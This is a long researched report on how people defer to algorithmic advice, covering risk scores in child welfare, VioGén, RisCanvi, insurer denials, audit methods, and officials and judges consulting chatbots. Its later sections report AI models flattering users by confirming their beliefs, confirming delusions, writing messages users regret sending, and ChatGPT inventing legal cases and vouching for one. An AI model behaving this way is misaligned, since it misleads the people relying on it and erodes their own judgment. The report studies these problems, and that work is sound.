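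Staff consulted the score more often as its effects faded. They may have learned from the score and begun to apply those lessons without it, or they may have looked at it and carried on as before. Either way, an agency that tracked only how often staff opened the tool would have thought its influence was growing. The influence of Virginia's sentencing tool on judges also declined, so Oberman's assumption that reliance builds with use doesn't fit either setting well.

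### When the score was wrong

A fault in the Allegheny tool let researchers study how staff respond to incorrect scores, which would have been hard to test ethically by design. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff saw incorrect scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

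Staff often noticed when a score was too low, and so avoided many errors of omission. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were mostly justified, since the agency went on to provide services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

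They were less successful with scores that were too high. At that time, a high enough score gave a report the label "mandatory screen-in", which meant that staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. Some of the mislabelled families would have been investigated anyway, since staff investigated about 45% of all reports. We don't know how many, so we can't say how much of the 57% was deference to the label.

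The tool may also have changed how staff read the records. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have deserved the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%. The rate was about the same whatever score the fault had produced, even when that score was more than 12 points too low. If staff had only been reacting to the displayed score, they should have investigated fewer of the reports where it was low. Perhaps they had learned which kinds of family history the tool treated as dangerous. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that county policy or the types of calls had changed at the time, but comparing two periods can't rule out other causes.

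### Overrides and racial disparities

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the Allegheny workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the tool's decisions were racially biased and workers reduced the bias by overriding them. The workers' overrides seem to have helped, whereas those of most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study were no better than random.

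Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They instead compared decisions before and after the county introduced it. Before then, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points. It also narrowed the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the tool, so they had an interest in showing that it did not worsen racial disparities.

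The two findings are compatible, since workers could make fairer decisions than the software alone and still be fairer with its help than they were before. Grimon and Mills found signs of both in Colorado. Teams with the score investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, while a rule based only on the score would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children. But only about 4% of the children in that trial were Black, so its findings on them are uncertain.

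In Allegheny County, the narrowing was greatest among high-risk reports, where the default usually applied. Some of the tool's influence may therefore have come from the county's rule for handling high scores. Similarly, the recommendation in Kentucky affected judges who could already hear the defendant's risk level.

### Why these workers kept their own judgment

The workers in these studies changed some of their decisions but seldom just followed the score. Three features of their jobs probably helped, although no study has tested them separately.

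Probably most important, the workers had information that the score lacked. Lange's account of deference allows users to depart from a system when they have a reason that is plausibly not reflected in its recommendation. This exception was available in every Colorado case, because the team had read the new report and the software had not processed it. In Allegheny County, staff could still look up the original records when the fault corrupted the score. They had also learned to assess families before the tool existed.

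Team discussion also helped, because a worker who wanted to follow a surprising score had to persuade colleagues, who might remember the family or know that a social worker was already visiting. Haim and Vaithianathan think group meetings make automation bias less likely to turn the software into the main decision-maker. But a team can reinforce its own mistakes, as the Douglas County workers may have done when they agreed on reasons to dismiss a score.

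The third feature is that workers in Colorado could choose whether to use the tool. Grimon and Mills report that those who ignored it faced no professional repercussions. Even so, one Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score". If supervisors regularly did that, workers might start to follow scores they didn't believe, as Albright suggests judges do to avoid blame.

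In an office without these features, someone who screens reports alone, has one minute for each and must explain every departure from the score would have good reasons to follow it. Some agencies record almost no overrides. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could investigate every high-scoring report unless the team gives a reason not to. They see a dilemma, because a tool that staff are free to ignore may achieve little, but requiring staff to use it gives it more control.

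A language model could also read the new report, which would weaken the workers' most common argument for overruling the software. It could summarise the family's records too. Its advice might be better as a result, but workers who relied on its summary would have less independent information for catching its mistakes, and they might lose the skill to catch them. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether staff who joined after the tool was introduced, and had never assessed families without it, would have noticed the same wrong scores.

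## Override records from systems in use

Researchers have run careful studies of judges and child-protection workers in only a few places. Many more organisations record how often their staff override the software's recommendations. Recorded override rates range from under 1% to more than 90%, but much of that spread comes from differences in how organisations count overrides.

### The recorded rates

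One of the lowest override rates comes from Poland, where job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles in 2014, based on an interview and a computer score. The profile determined what help a person could get. Staff could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

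Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* notes that professionals make the final decision, but that their evaluations seem to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. In 2021, Saura and Aragó reported in the newspaper La Vanguardia that staff disagreed with RisCanvi 3.2% of the time.

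In most of Spain, police use VioGén, which rates how likely a woman who has reported domestic violence is to be attacked again. Officers keep its rating about 95% of the time. A New York Times investigation, republished by The Star in 2024, attributed that figure to officials, but it appears to be much older. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) and Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) both trace it to a 2014 study. Police have used several versions of VioGén's form since then.

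Override rates are much higher for hospital prescribing software, which warns doctors when an order looks dangerous, for example because the patient is allergic to the drug. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Nanji, Slight and colleagues reported a rate of about 53% in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014).

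| System | Decision | Period | Override rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Help for an unemployed person | From 2014 | Under 1% of cases | Niklas and colleagues |
| RisCanvi | A prisoner's risk of reoffending | Reported in 2021 | 3.2% of cases | Saura and Aragó |
| VioGén | A woman's risk of another attack | 2014 study | About 5% of cases | AlgorithmWatch |
| Drug alerts, various settings | Whether to go ahead with an order | Studies up to 2006 | 49–96% of alerts | van der Sijs and colleagues |
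| Drug alerts, outpatients | Whether to go ahead with an order | 2009–2011 | About 53% of alerts | Nanji and colleagues |

Unlike the other rates, the hospital rates cover only cases where the person and the software disagree. VioGén assigns a risk level to every case, including those where the officer would have chosen the same level anyway. A drug alert appears only after a doctor has chosen a drug that the software flags. An override rate of 90% for alerts therefore corresponds to a switch rate of about 10%.

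Suppose that software objects to 5% of a hospital's drug orders and doctors dismiss 90% of its alerts. The doctors then go against the software in 4.5% of all orders. Their agreement rate of 95.5% is almost the same as the figure for VioGén, although they accept only 10% of the alerts.

### How a VioGén rating sets protection

When a woman reports an attack, a police officer answers 35 questions about the violence, the abuser and her circumstances. A formula gives some answers more weight than others and produces a risk level. The ministry has not published the formula.

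The level largely determines what protection she gets. The Star reported that women at low risk mainly get follow-up calls, while higher levels bring police patrols and monitoring of the abuser, and extreme risk brings round-the-clock protection. The ministry's current rules, Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), make a set of measures compulsory at each level. They also require the next assessment within 72 hours for extreme risk, 7 days for high risk and 30 days for medium risk. For low risk, the deadline is 60 days if a court has ordered protective measures and 90 days if it hasn't.

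Under the same rules, the officer makes the final decision on the risk level but can only raise it, and only because of signs of danger that the form doesn't capture. An officer who thinks a rating is too high therefore cannot record an override, and one who thinks the formula gives too little weight to a threat already on the form has no clear grounds for raising the rating.

The override rate may also miss some disagreement. Officers can redo the form as often as necessary before they send the police report to court, within 72 hours, and only the last version counts. This lets them add new evidence, but an officer who dislikes a rating could also change an answer they were unsure of until the rating changes. The final record would then show full agreement with the software.

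### Women whom the system rated as low risk

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack at their home outside Madrid. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. She went home that night without further protection, according to The Star, and he killed her seven weeks later.

The police may have had too little information to question the rating. Hemid's neighbours told reporters that officers never interviewed them, and a police report noted that she was tired and wanted to go home. With more information, the officer might have answered the form differently, and the software might have produced a different rating. The rating also influenced people other than the officer who signed it. Hemid won a restraining order, but her husband largely ignored it. Her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help and recalled being told that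 the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score".

In an earlier case near Seville, a judge cited VioGén's rating when refusing a restraining order to Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband killed her about a month later, in 2016. A newspaper reported that VioGén had rated her risk as negligible, which was then the lowest level. But del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a court ruling from September 2020, apparently about the same case, in which the algorithm rated the risk "low" and officers recorded the lowest level without making further inquiries. If that is right, the officers overrode the software and made the assessment worse, and an override log would have counted the change as human judgment.

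The Times examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after VioGén had assessed them. VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) as being at negligible or low risk, but about 83% of active cases were at those two levels at the time of the investigation. The other 17% of cases accounted for 44% of the killings, so women with higher ratings were nearly four times as likely to be among those killed.

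This comparison is rough, because the killings cover many years and extra protection presumably saved some women with higher ratings. It suggests that the ratings carried information about who was in danger, but most of the deaths occurred among women who got the least protection, because that group was so large.

The 55 ratings also can't show how many of these deaths happened because officers deferred to VioGén. That depends on whether officers working without it would have seen more danger. In some cases they might have sent the woman home with even less protection.

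### The ministry's defence and the redesign

Spain's interior ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. It adds that killings are too rare to predict accurately. About 0.03% of the 814,000 women in the system had been killed after an assessment. According to government figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since VioGén began in 2007. Juan José López Ossorio, who helped create it, said, "If it weren't for this, we would have more homicides."

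VioGén gave police a standard way to follow up cases, which may explain much of the fall in repeat attacks. But the fall doesn't show that officers use the ratings well. Spain also created other protections under a 2004 law on violence against women, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from VioGén's. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, the criminologist Juan José Medina says that studies of how the tool influences the police and courts haven't been done.

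The government announced a redesigned system, VioGén 2, in January 2025. Officials described it as a long-planned update, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new system requires police to enter more information, offers some victims personal safety plans, and abolishes the "negligible" level. The new instruction acknowledges that this label was hard to reconcile with the serious attacks that sometimes followed.

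The new rules took effect on 30 June 2025. In February, a woman named Lina had died in a fire at her home in Benalmádena, and police arrested her former partner. Removing the lowest label would not have helped her, because VioGén had rated her risk as medium three weeks before she died. Her next assessment wasn't yet due, and a court had refused her a restraining order.

By September 2026, VioGén had 106,549 active cases, 21 of them at extreme risk (Europa Press, *Interior detecta en VioGén 106.549 casos activos*, 2026). In November, Spain's transparency council gave the Interior Ministry ten days to hand over records of technical faults in both versions (Sánchez, *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*, 2026). After analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders, the ministry is now preparing another protocol with new risk factors. The next government will have to introduce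 it, according to Borraz (*El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, 2026).

### Why staff rarely override

Staff can usually accept a recommendation with one click, but they must give an explanation to override it. Overriding is therefore slower even for staff who are confident in their own judgment, and the extra time matters more when their workload is heavy.

Suppose an official works eight hours a day and needs 3 minutes to accept a recommendation after a quick check, or 20 minutes to override it and write down the reasons. With 100 cases a day, the official has time to override at most 10. With 130 cases the limit is 5, and with 150 it is 1. The highest possible override rate would fall from 10% to less than 1%, even if the official's opinion of the software stayed the same.

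Workloads in some of these offices are heavy. A Spanish police union told the Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026) reports that the specialist units meant to provide fuller assessments of victims are overloaded or were never set up. In Catalonia, prison boards made about 45,000 decisions on prisoners' classification and leave in 2023, or roughly 870 a week.

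Eticas cites earlier work suggesting that Spanish officers question VioGén less when they are busier. Workload may be the reason, but busy officers may also handle different kinds of cases. Showing that workload is responsible would require comparing similar cases handled under different workloads.

Fear of blame can also discourage overrides. Niklas and colleagues found that Polish staff worried about repercussions from supervisors, lacked time, and believed the computer was objective. Like Kentucky's judges, they may have felt safer following the software than risking blame for a mistaken override.

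Fear of blame can also lead people to override the software. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, told the Times that people credit the system when it succeeds and treat its failures as human error. An officer who expects to be blamed for the system's mistakes has a reason to raise a doubtful rating, although that commits colleagues to more work. Doctors have a stronger reason to override a bad drug alert, because they remain responsible for a patient who needs the drug.

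Override rates also depend on the quality of the advice. Staff should rarely override software that is nearly always right, but doctors learn to dismiss warnings from a system that flags harmless prescriptions. Nanji and colleagues judged only about half of the overrides they reviewed to be appropriate, which means the doctors dismissed many alerts that deserved attention. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove careful review, as the judges who overrode risk scores at random also showed.

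Accurate advice is a less plausible explanation for RisCanvi's low override rate. A summary of an audit held by the Catalan justice department, *auditoria algorisme riscanvi resum executiu*, reports that the full version of the tool missed 72% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend violently and wrongly flagged about 10% of those who did not. According to the audit, the tool's thresholds are set to limit false alarms, so it tends to give low or medium ratings.

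If 10 prisoners in 100 would reoffend violently, those rates imply that the tool misses about 7 of them and wrongly flags about 9 others. That is about 16 errors per 100 prisoners, while staff override about 3 ratings per 100. Even if every override were correct, most of the errors would remain. Overriding more often might not help, though, because staff may be unable to tell which ratings are wrong.

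### Insurers that approve denials in bulk

US health insurers provide the clearest evidence of review too fast to be genuine. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Rucker, Miller and Armstrong of ProPublica described PxDx, a system that identified claims where the diagnosis didn't match a list of accepted reasons for a test or treatment. Company doctors then signed off the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

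No one can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so these doctors were signing off on denials without reading the files, though that doesn't show the denials were wrong. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology that speeds up payment for routine tests, and that the reviews took place after patients had been treated. Patients sued in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to proceed.

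UnitedHealth faces a different accusation over nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Ross and Herman of STAT reported in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023) that managers set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's predictions. If so, staff rarely departed from the predictions because of company policy, and they could lose their jobs for using their own judgment. UnitedHealth replies that the tool guides planning and that its doctors, not the tool, make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules and the patient's plan.

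Plaintiffs in a Minnesota lawsuit claim that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, because patients who appealed denials won about nine times in ten. But they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Of 1,000 patients who lost coverage, two would appeal and one or two would win. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the results are weak evidence about the other 998. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue.

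Some managers would rather give up individual review than pretend to do it. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff and contract cuts. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

Rojas was discussing AI agents in IT, not benefit decisions, and wanted them to have minimal privileges and operate only with strong risk management and continuous monitoring. An official from US Customs and Border Protection at the same event favoured keeping humans in the loop. Rojas's proposal gives the software more formal authority, but it makes clear that nobody is checking each action. An agency whose reviewer has no time to review has lost the same control and may not realise it.

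### Audits that test the reviewers

A low override rate is equally consistent with good advice, deference and rubber-stamping. To tell them apart, an organisation has to collect evidence that ordinary logs don't contain.

The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many the staff catch. Airports already do something similar by projecting fictional weapons into X-ray images of bags. An agency could assign deliberately wrong scores to copies of old cases and mix them into its normal work, provided it removed them before anyone acted on them. If a reviewer missed all 30 planted errors, we could be fairly confident that they catch no more than about one in ten errors of that kind. The faulty scores in Allegheny County provided such a test by accident, and staff caught many of them.

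Review times add a second piece of information:

| What staff are doing | Override rate | Planted errors caught | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking advice that is usually right | Low | Most | Enough to read the file |
| Reading the file, then deferring | Low | Few | Enough to read the file |
| Rubber-stamping | Low | Almost none | Often too little |

Short review times are better evidence of poor review than long ones are of careful review. Someone who decides in 1.2 seconds can't have read the file, but someone who keeps it open for ten minutes may have been away from their desk. Auditors could also check which documents staff opened, and whether they spent longer on cases where the score was wrong.

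Staff who know about planted errors may be more alert than usual. This helps the people whose cases they handle, but it makes the test results look better than they would in ordinary practice. Obvious planted errors, such as a wrong age, are also easier to spot than a plausible but mistaken rating.

A blind second review avoids some of these problems. The agency gives a random sample of real files to experienced staff who can't see the score. If their decisions match the software's advice in 80% of cases, and the original staff, who saw the score, matched it in 95%, the net switch rate is 75% by the formula used earlier. Part of that gap could come from differences between the two groups of staff, so the agency should assign reviewers at random and have two people review some files blind, to see how often they disagree even without the score.

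Nobody outside the ministry has been able to run such tests on VioGén. Eticas offered a free, confidential internal audit in 2018, but the ministry never accepted. Eticas's external audit relied on public information and the experiences of women who had used the system. López Ossorio dismissed that audit because it didn't use VioGén's data, and told the BBC he feared an external audit could compromise the women's security. That is a good reason to control access to the files, but police officers who already have access could conduct a blind review without the ministry releasing the files.

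## Officials and executives who consult language models

VioGén rates every case, so auditors can count how often police officers depart from its ratings. There is no way to do this when a minister asks a chatbot a question between meetings. Most of what we know about leaders' use of language models comes from interviews, freedom-of-information requests, surveys, and mistakes that became public.

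Officials and executives may ask a language model for facts, arguments or an opinion, have it draft a text that they then edit and sign, or let its answer settle a decision. Authority clearly passes to the model in the last case, but the first two uses can also transfer some of it, because a summary or a first draft affects which options a person considers.

### What ministers have disclosed

In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat for a second opinion, asking questions such as "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" Critics replied that Swedes had elected Kristersson, not ChatGPT, Min reports in *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* His press secretary called the chatbots a "sounding board" and said no security-sensitive information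 went into them.

Kristersson's account suggests that he keeps control. People who ask for a second opinion usually already have a view, and asking for the opposite view is a good way to test it. But this is only his own account, and he did not name a decision that a chatbot had changed or confirmed. In Anthropic's trial with professional analysts, few people mentioned the AI when they explained choices it had influenced.

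British records are more informative because they include the questions themselves. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT queries of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would give him the widest audience, and what terms such as "quantum" meant, according to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*. *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals* (Villegas, 2025) reported that ChatGPT answered the question about small businesses with a ten-point list of barriers. The list was advice on a policy question in Kyle's own department, but it can't show on its own whether any of the points affected a policy or whether his officials had already made them.

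Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, according to a freedom-of-information response that Tech.eu reported in 2026. Both use AI in private, and Narayan has used ChatGPT for what he called "core research". A minister's private use of AI can also influence public decisions.

Ministers who avoid chatbots may still receive AI advice through their staff. The British government uses a tool called Consult to analyse responses to public consultations, including more than 50,000 for a review of the water industry. A spokesperson said that ministers steer this work and make the final decisions. They have formal authority, but a minister who reads a summary of 50,000 responses can't easily tell what it left out.

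Other politicians have described using AI to draft speeches and parliamentary questions. The Scottish MP Graham Leadbitter said he chooses the subject and evidence for his AI-written speeches, then checks that the result matches what he wants to achieve. Olle Thorell, a member of Sweden's parliament, used ChatGPT to write 180 questions to ministers. In both cases the politician seems to have set the aim. Thorell's critics objected mainly to the burden on ministers' staff, who had to answer every question by a deadline.

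### Drafting federal rules

The US Department of Transportation has gone further by planning to have Google's Gemini write regulations. ProPublica reported the plan in early 2026, based on department records and interviews with six staff members. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter reportedly said that Gemini could do 80–90% of the work of writing a rule. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, later told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and be ready for White House review within 30 days, and meeting notes quote him as saying, "We want good enough."

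One employee understood the plan to mean that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product". Proofreaders can catch an invented court case or a wrong date, but they don't normally ask whether the rule should have a different safety threshold or exempt different companies. If Gemini fills in those details and staff check only the text, Gemini has made some of the decisions. Staff may also be less able to question a draft than before. The department employed about 57,000 people in January 2025 and almost 4,000 fewer a year later, and its losses included more than 100 lawyers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, those cuts lower *E*, the chance that the person with formal authority knows enough to choose.

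The plan's defenders could reply that Gemini would write mostly boilerplate. The presenter reportedly called much of a rule's introductory text "word salad", and the sample Gemini produced at the demonstration seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. If officials choose the policy before a model writes the explanation, they keep control of the decision. But American agencies must give reasons for their rules, and reasons a model writes afterwards may not be the ones that led officials to choose the policy.

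ProPublica found one rule that the department had already drafted with AI, a Federal Aviation Administration rule that was unpublished at the time. Without seeing the successive drafts, we can't tell whether AI changed what the rule requires. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that the department was leading a wider federal effort, and one called the claim "a marketing thing".

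Other agencies use AI at different stages of rulemaking. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to analyse public comments. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. Such a tool has influence before drafting starts, because it picks the candidates for repeal. Officials can reject its suggestions, but they may make errors of omission by never considering the rules it didn't pick.

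Some announced tools may have had no influence. The campaign group Public Citizen, which opposes unrestricted use of AI in rulemaking, describes a deregulation tool called SweetREX that its creator pitched to the federal housing department. The group could not determine whether the department used it.

### Judges and lawyers

A few judges have published their conversations with chatbots, and in two such cases the advice apparently did not change the result. In 2023 the Colombian judge Juan Manuel Padilla asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from fees for therapy, and quoted its answer in a ruling for the child. Colombia's Constitutional Court later accepted that he had reached his decision before asking. In 2024 the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". He published their answers in a separate opinion,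 although the court decided the case on another point.

Advice that arrives during a hearing has more chance to affect the outcome. Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, said in March 2026 that he had recently used an AI tool mid-hearing to research a question that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

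To find out how common such uses are, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, sent a survey to a random sample of 502 American federal judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, about 62% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% did so every week or every day. The survey also asked what they used AI for:

| Use in judicial work | Share of 110 judges |
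|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

Judges therefore mostly consult AI, and few draft or decide with it. Only two judges, 1.8% of those who replied, reported using it to make decisions. Even if the judges who replied were typical, the true share among federal judges could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 6%. The survey also didn't define "make decisions", so the two may not have meant rulings.

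Research is also hard to separate from decisions. One judge uses AI on broad questions to "help steer me towards appropriate authority or precedent". The precedents a judge reads can determine the ruling, and a judge who never sees the strongest opposing case has no reason to look for it.

Some judges probably under-reported their AI use. Fifteen who ticked "I don't use AI in my work" had said earlier in the survey that they used at least one of the listed tools. Judges also reported that about 40% of chambers had other staff who used AI for legal research, and several judges didn't know whether their staff did. One judge used no AI tools but received findings from a spouse who did.

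Two incidents in 2025 show how AI text can reach a signed order without the judge knowing. In New Jersey, an intern used ChatGPT for research on a securities case, although the judge, Julien Neals, did not allow it. In Mississippi, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used the AI search service Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order. Errors in the resulting orders included misquoted state law, names of people unconnected to the case and invented quotations attributed to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

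Both judges withdrew their orders and explained in letters that early drafts had gone onto the court record without the usual review. Wingate (2025) wrote that the mistakes did not involve "core legal reasoning or the ultimate judgment". If so, AI introduced errors into the text of his order but did not change who won. But his letter doesn't describe what he thought before he saw a draft, so outsiders can't check this.

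Lawyers in the cases spotted the errors. In New Jersey that took about three weeks, from the opinion on 30 June to the defence's letter on 22 July (Neals, 2025). Opposing lawyers are good at noticing quotations wrongly attributed to their clients. They would have had much less to object to if the draft had cited only real cases but left out the ones that favoured their side.

Courts have punished many lawyers for citing cases that language models invented. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that relied on cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was. The lawyer clearly deferred to ChatGPT, since he could have looked up the case in a legal database. The invented cases did not change the outcome of the client's suit, which the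 judge dismissed because it was filed too late.

Such sanctions are a poor measure of how much lawyers defer to AI, because invented cases are unusually easy to detect, while bad advice about whether to settle can't be detected from a court filing. We also can't tell from the sanctions how many lawyers used AI and checked its work.

### Executives

Business leaders have fewer duties than officials to disclose how they decide, and companies that sell AI sponsor some of the surveys. In a 2025 survey of 300 senior American executives for the software company SAP, 44% said that, based on AI insights, they would override a decision they had already planned. That is the share of executives who said they would do so, not the share of decisions that AI reverses, though headlines about such figures can suggest otherwise.

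The survey is weak evidence for that. SAP sells AI products to the kinds of companies these executives run, so it benefits if AI advice appears normal and influential. The executives also said what they would do, not what they had done. An executive could truthfully answer yes whether they changed one decision in a career or one every day. And "AI insights" might mean a chatbot's opinion or a sales forecast from ordinary business software.

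A survey could do better by asking executives to list their last ten important decisions and, for each, what they had intended before consulting AI and what they finally did. They would still have to recall their earlier intentions from memory. The experiment on forecasts of Nvidia's share price avoided this problem by recording each executive's first forecast.

### What 1.5 million conversations contain

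AI companies can observe what people ask. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" rather than disempowerment because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

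A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three scales. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| What the conversation could distort | Meaning of "severe" | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The model confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
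| Values | The user systematically hands over moral judgment | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe rates are uncertain. When Sharma and colleagues compared Opus's ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level of each other, but a moderate conversation rated as severe would still count as within one level. For actions, moderate conversations were about 50 times as common as severe ones, so if Opus had wrongly rated 2% of them as severe, those errors could account for the entire severe rate. Errors in the other direction would make the rate too low. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

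Users mostly asked for this kind of help, with questions like "what should I do", and usually accepted the reply with little resistance. When the subject was a belief, the model most often flattered users by confirming what they already thought. When it was an action, the model most often wrote complete scripts, such as messages to a partner, which users appeared to send unchanged. Some regretted sending them and said things like "it wasn't me".

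The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgment, often saying they regretted it. But it stayed above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

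Oberman's model includes an adviser that gains approval by building reliance, and these ratings offer some support for that concern. A company that trained its models only to earn a thumbs up might encourage conversations that users later regret. Anthropic's training appears to aim for more than a thumbs up. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models it uses to score answers during training. On 360 prompts written to invite such replies, the scores neither favoured nor discouraged them much.

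The study can't show how much control officials and executives give up, because it did not cover business accounts and nobody knows how many of the consumers were ministers or managers. The potential for distortion was moderate or severe in about 1% of conversations on business and finance, about 3% of those on law and government, and 8–10% of those on relationships and lifestyle. The law and government category includes consumers' questions about matters such as parking fines, so the 3% isn't an estimate for government offices.

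The scales also don't measure real authority. Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from deference, which they consider harmless in many situations. An official who has Claude draft an entire regulation and signs it might be rated "none", because the work is technical. A prime minister who let Claude settle one question of war and peace probably wouldn't be rated severe on the action scale, because that rating requires handing over many decisions. The scale reflects how much of a person's life the model directs, but a single government decision can affect millions of people.

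### Advice that leaves no record

A risk score gives one recommendation per case, and the agency stores it, but chatbot advice often doesn't take this form. Suppose a minister later adopts a policy addressing three of the ten barriers on ChatGPT's list. It isn't obvious whether that counts as following the advice, ignoring most of it, or doing what the department had planned anyway, so neither the agreement rate nor the switch rate has a clear meaning here.

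Users can also influence the advice, either by rephrasing a question until the chatbot gives the answer they wanted or by mentioning their own view and having the chatbot endorse it. The final decision then matches the advice, but only because the user shaped the advice. The flattery in Sharma and colleagues' data suggests that this happens. An auditor would need the whole conversation, including the answers the user rejected, to detect it.

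Public bodies might not keep their officials' conversations with language models. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* leaves each federal agency to decide which AI material is an official record. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates the guidance to 21 August 2026. If an agency relied on an AI answer to make a decision, the guidance counts that as one reason to treat the answer as a record. Answers the agency never acts on are probably not records, and agencies can discard them. An agency can also destroy an "intermediary" record, one it used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists.

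These rules are sensible for managing paperwork, since few people want an archive of every abandoned search, but they would make it very difficult to study how much models influence decisions. If an agency kept the advice it followed and deleted the advice it rejected, its files would show nearly perfect agreement with the model. If it deleted a model's first draft once staff had produced the next one, nobody could compare the two to see which choices came from the model.

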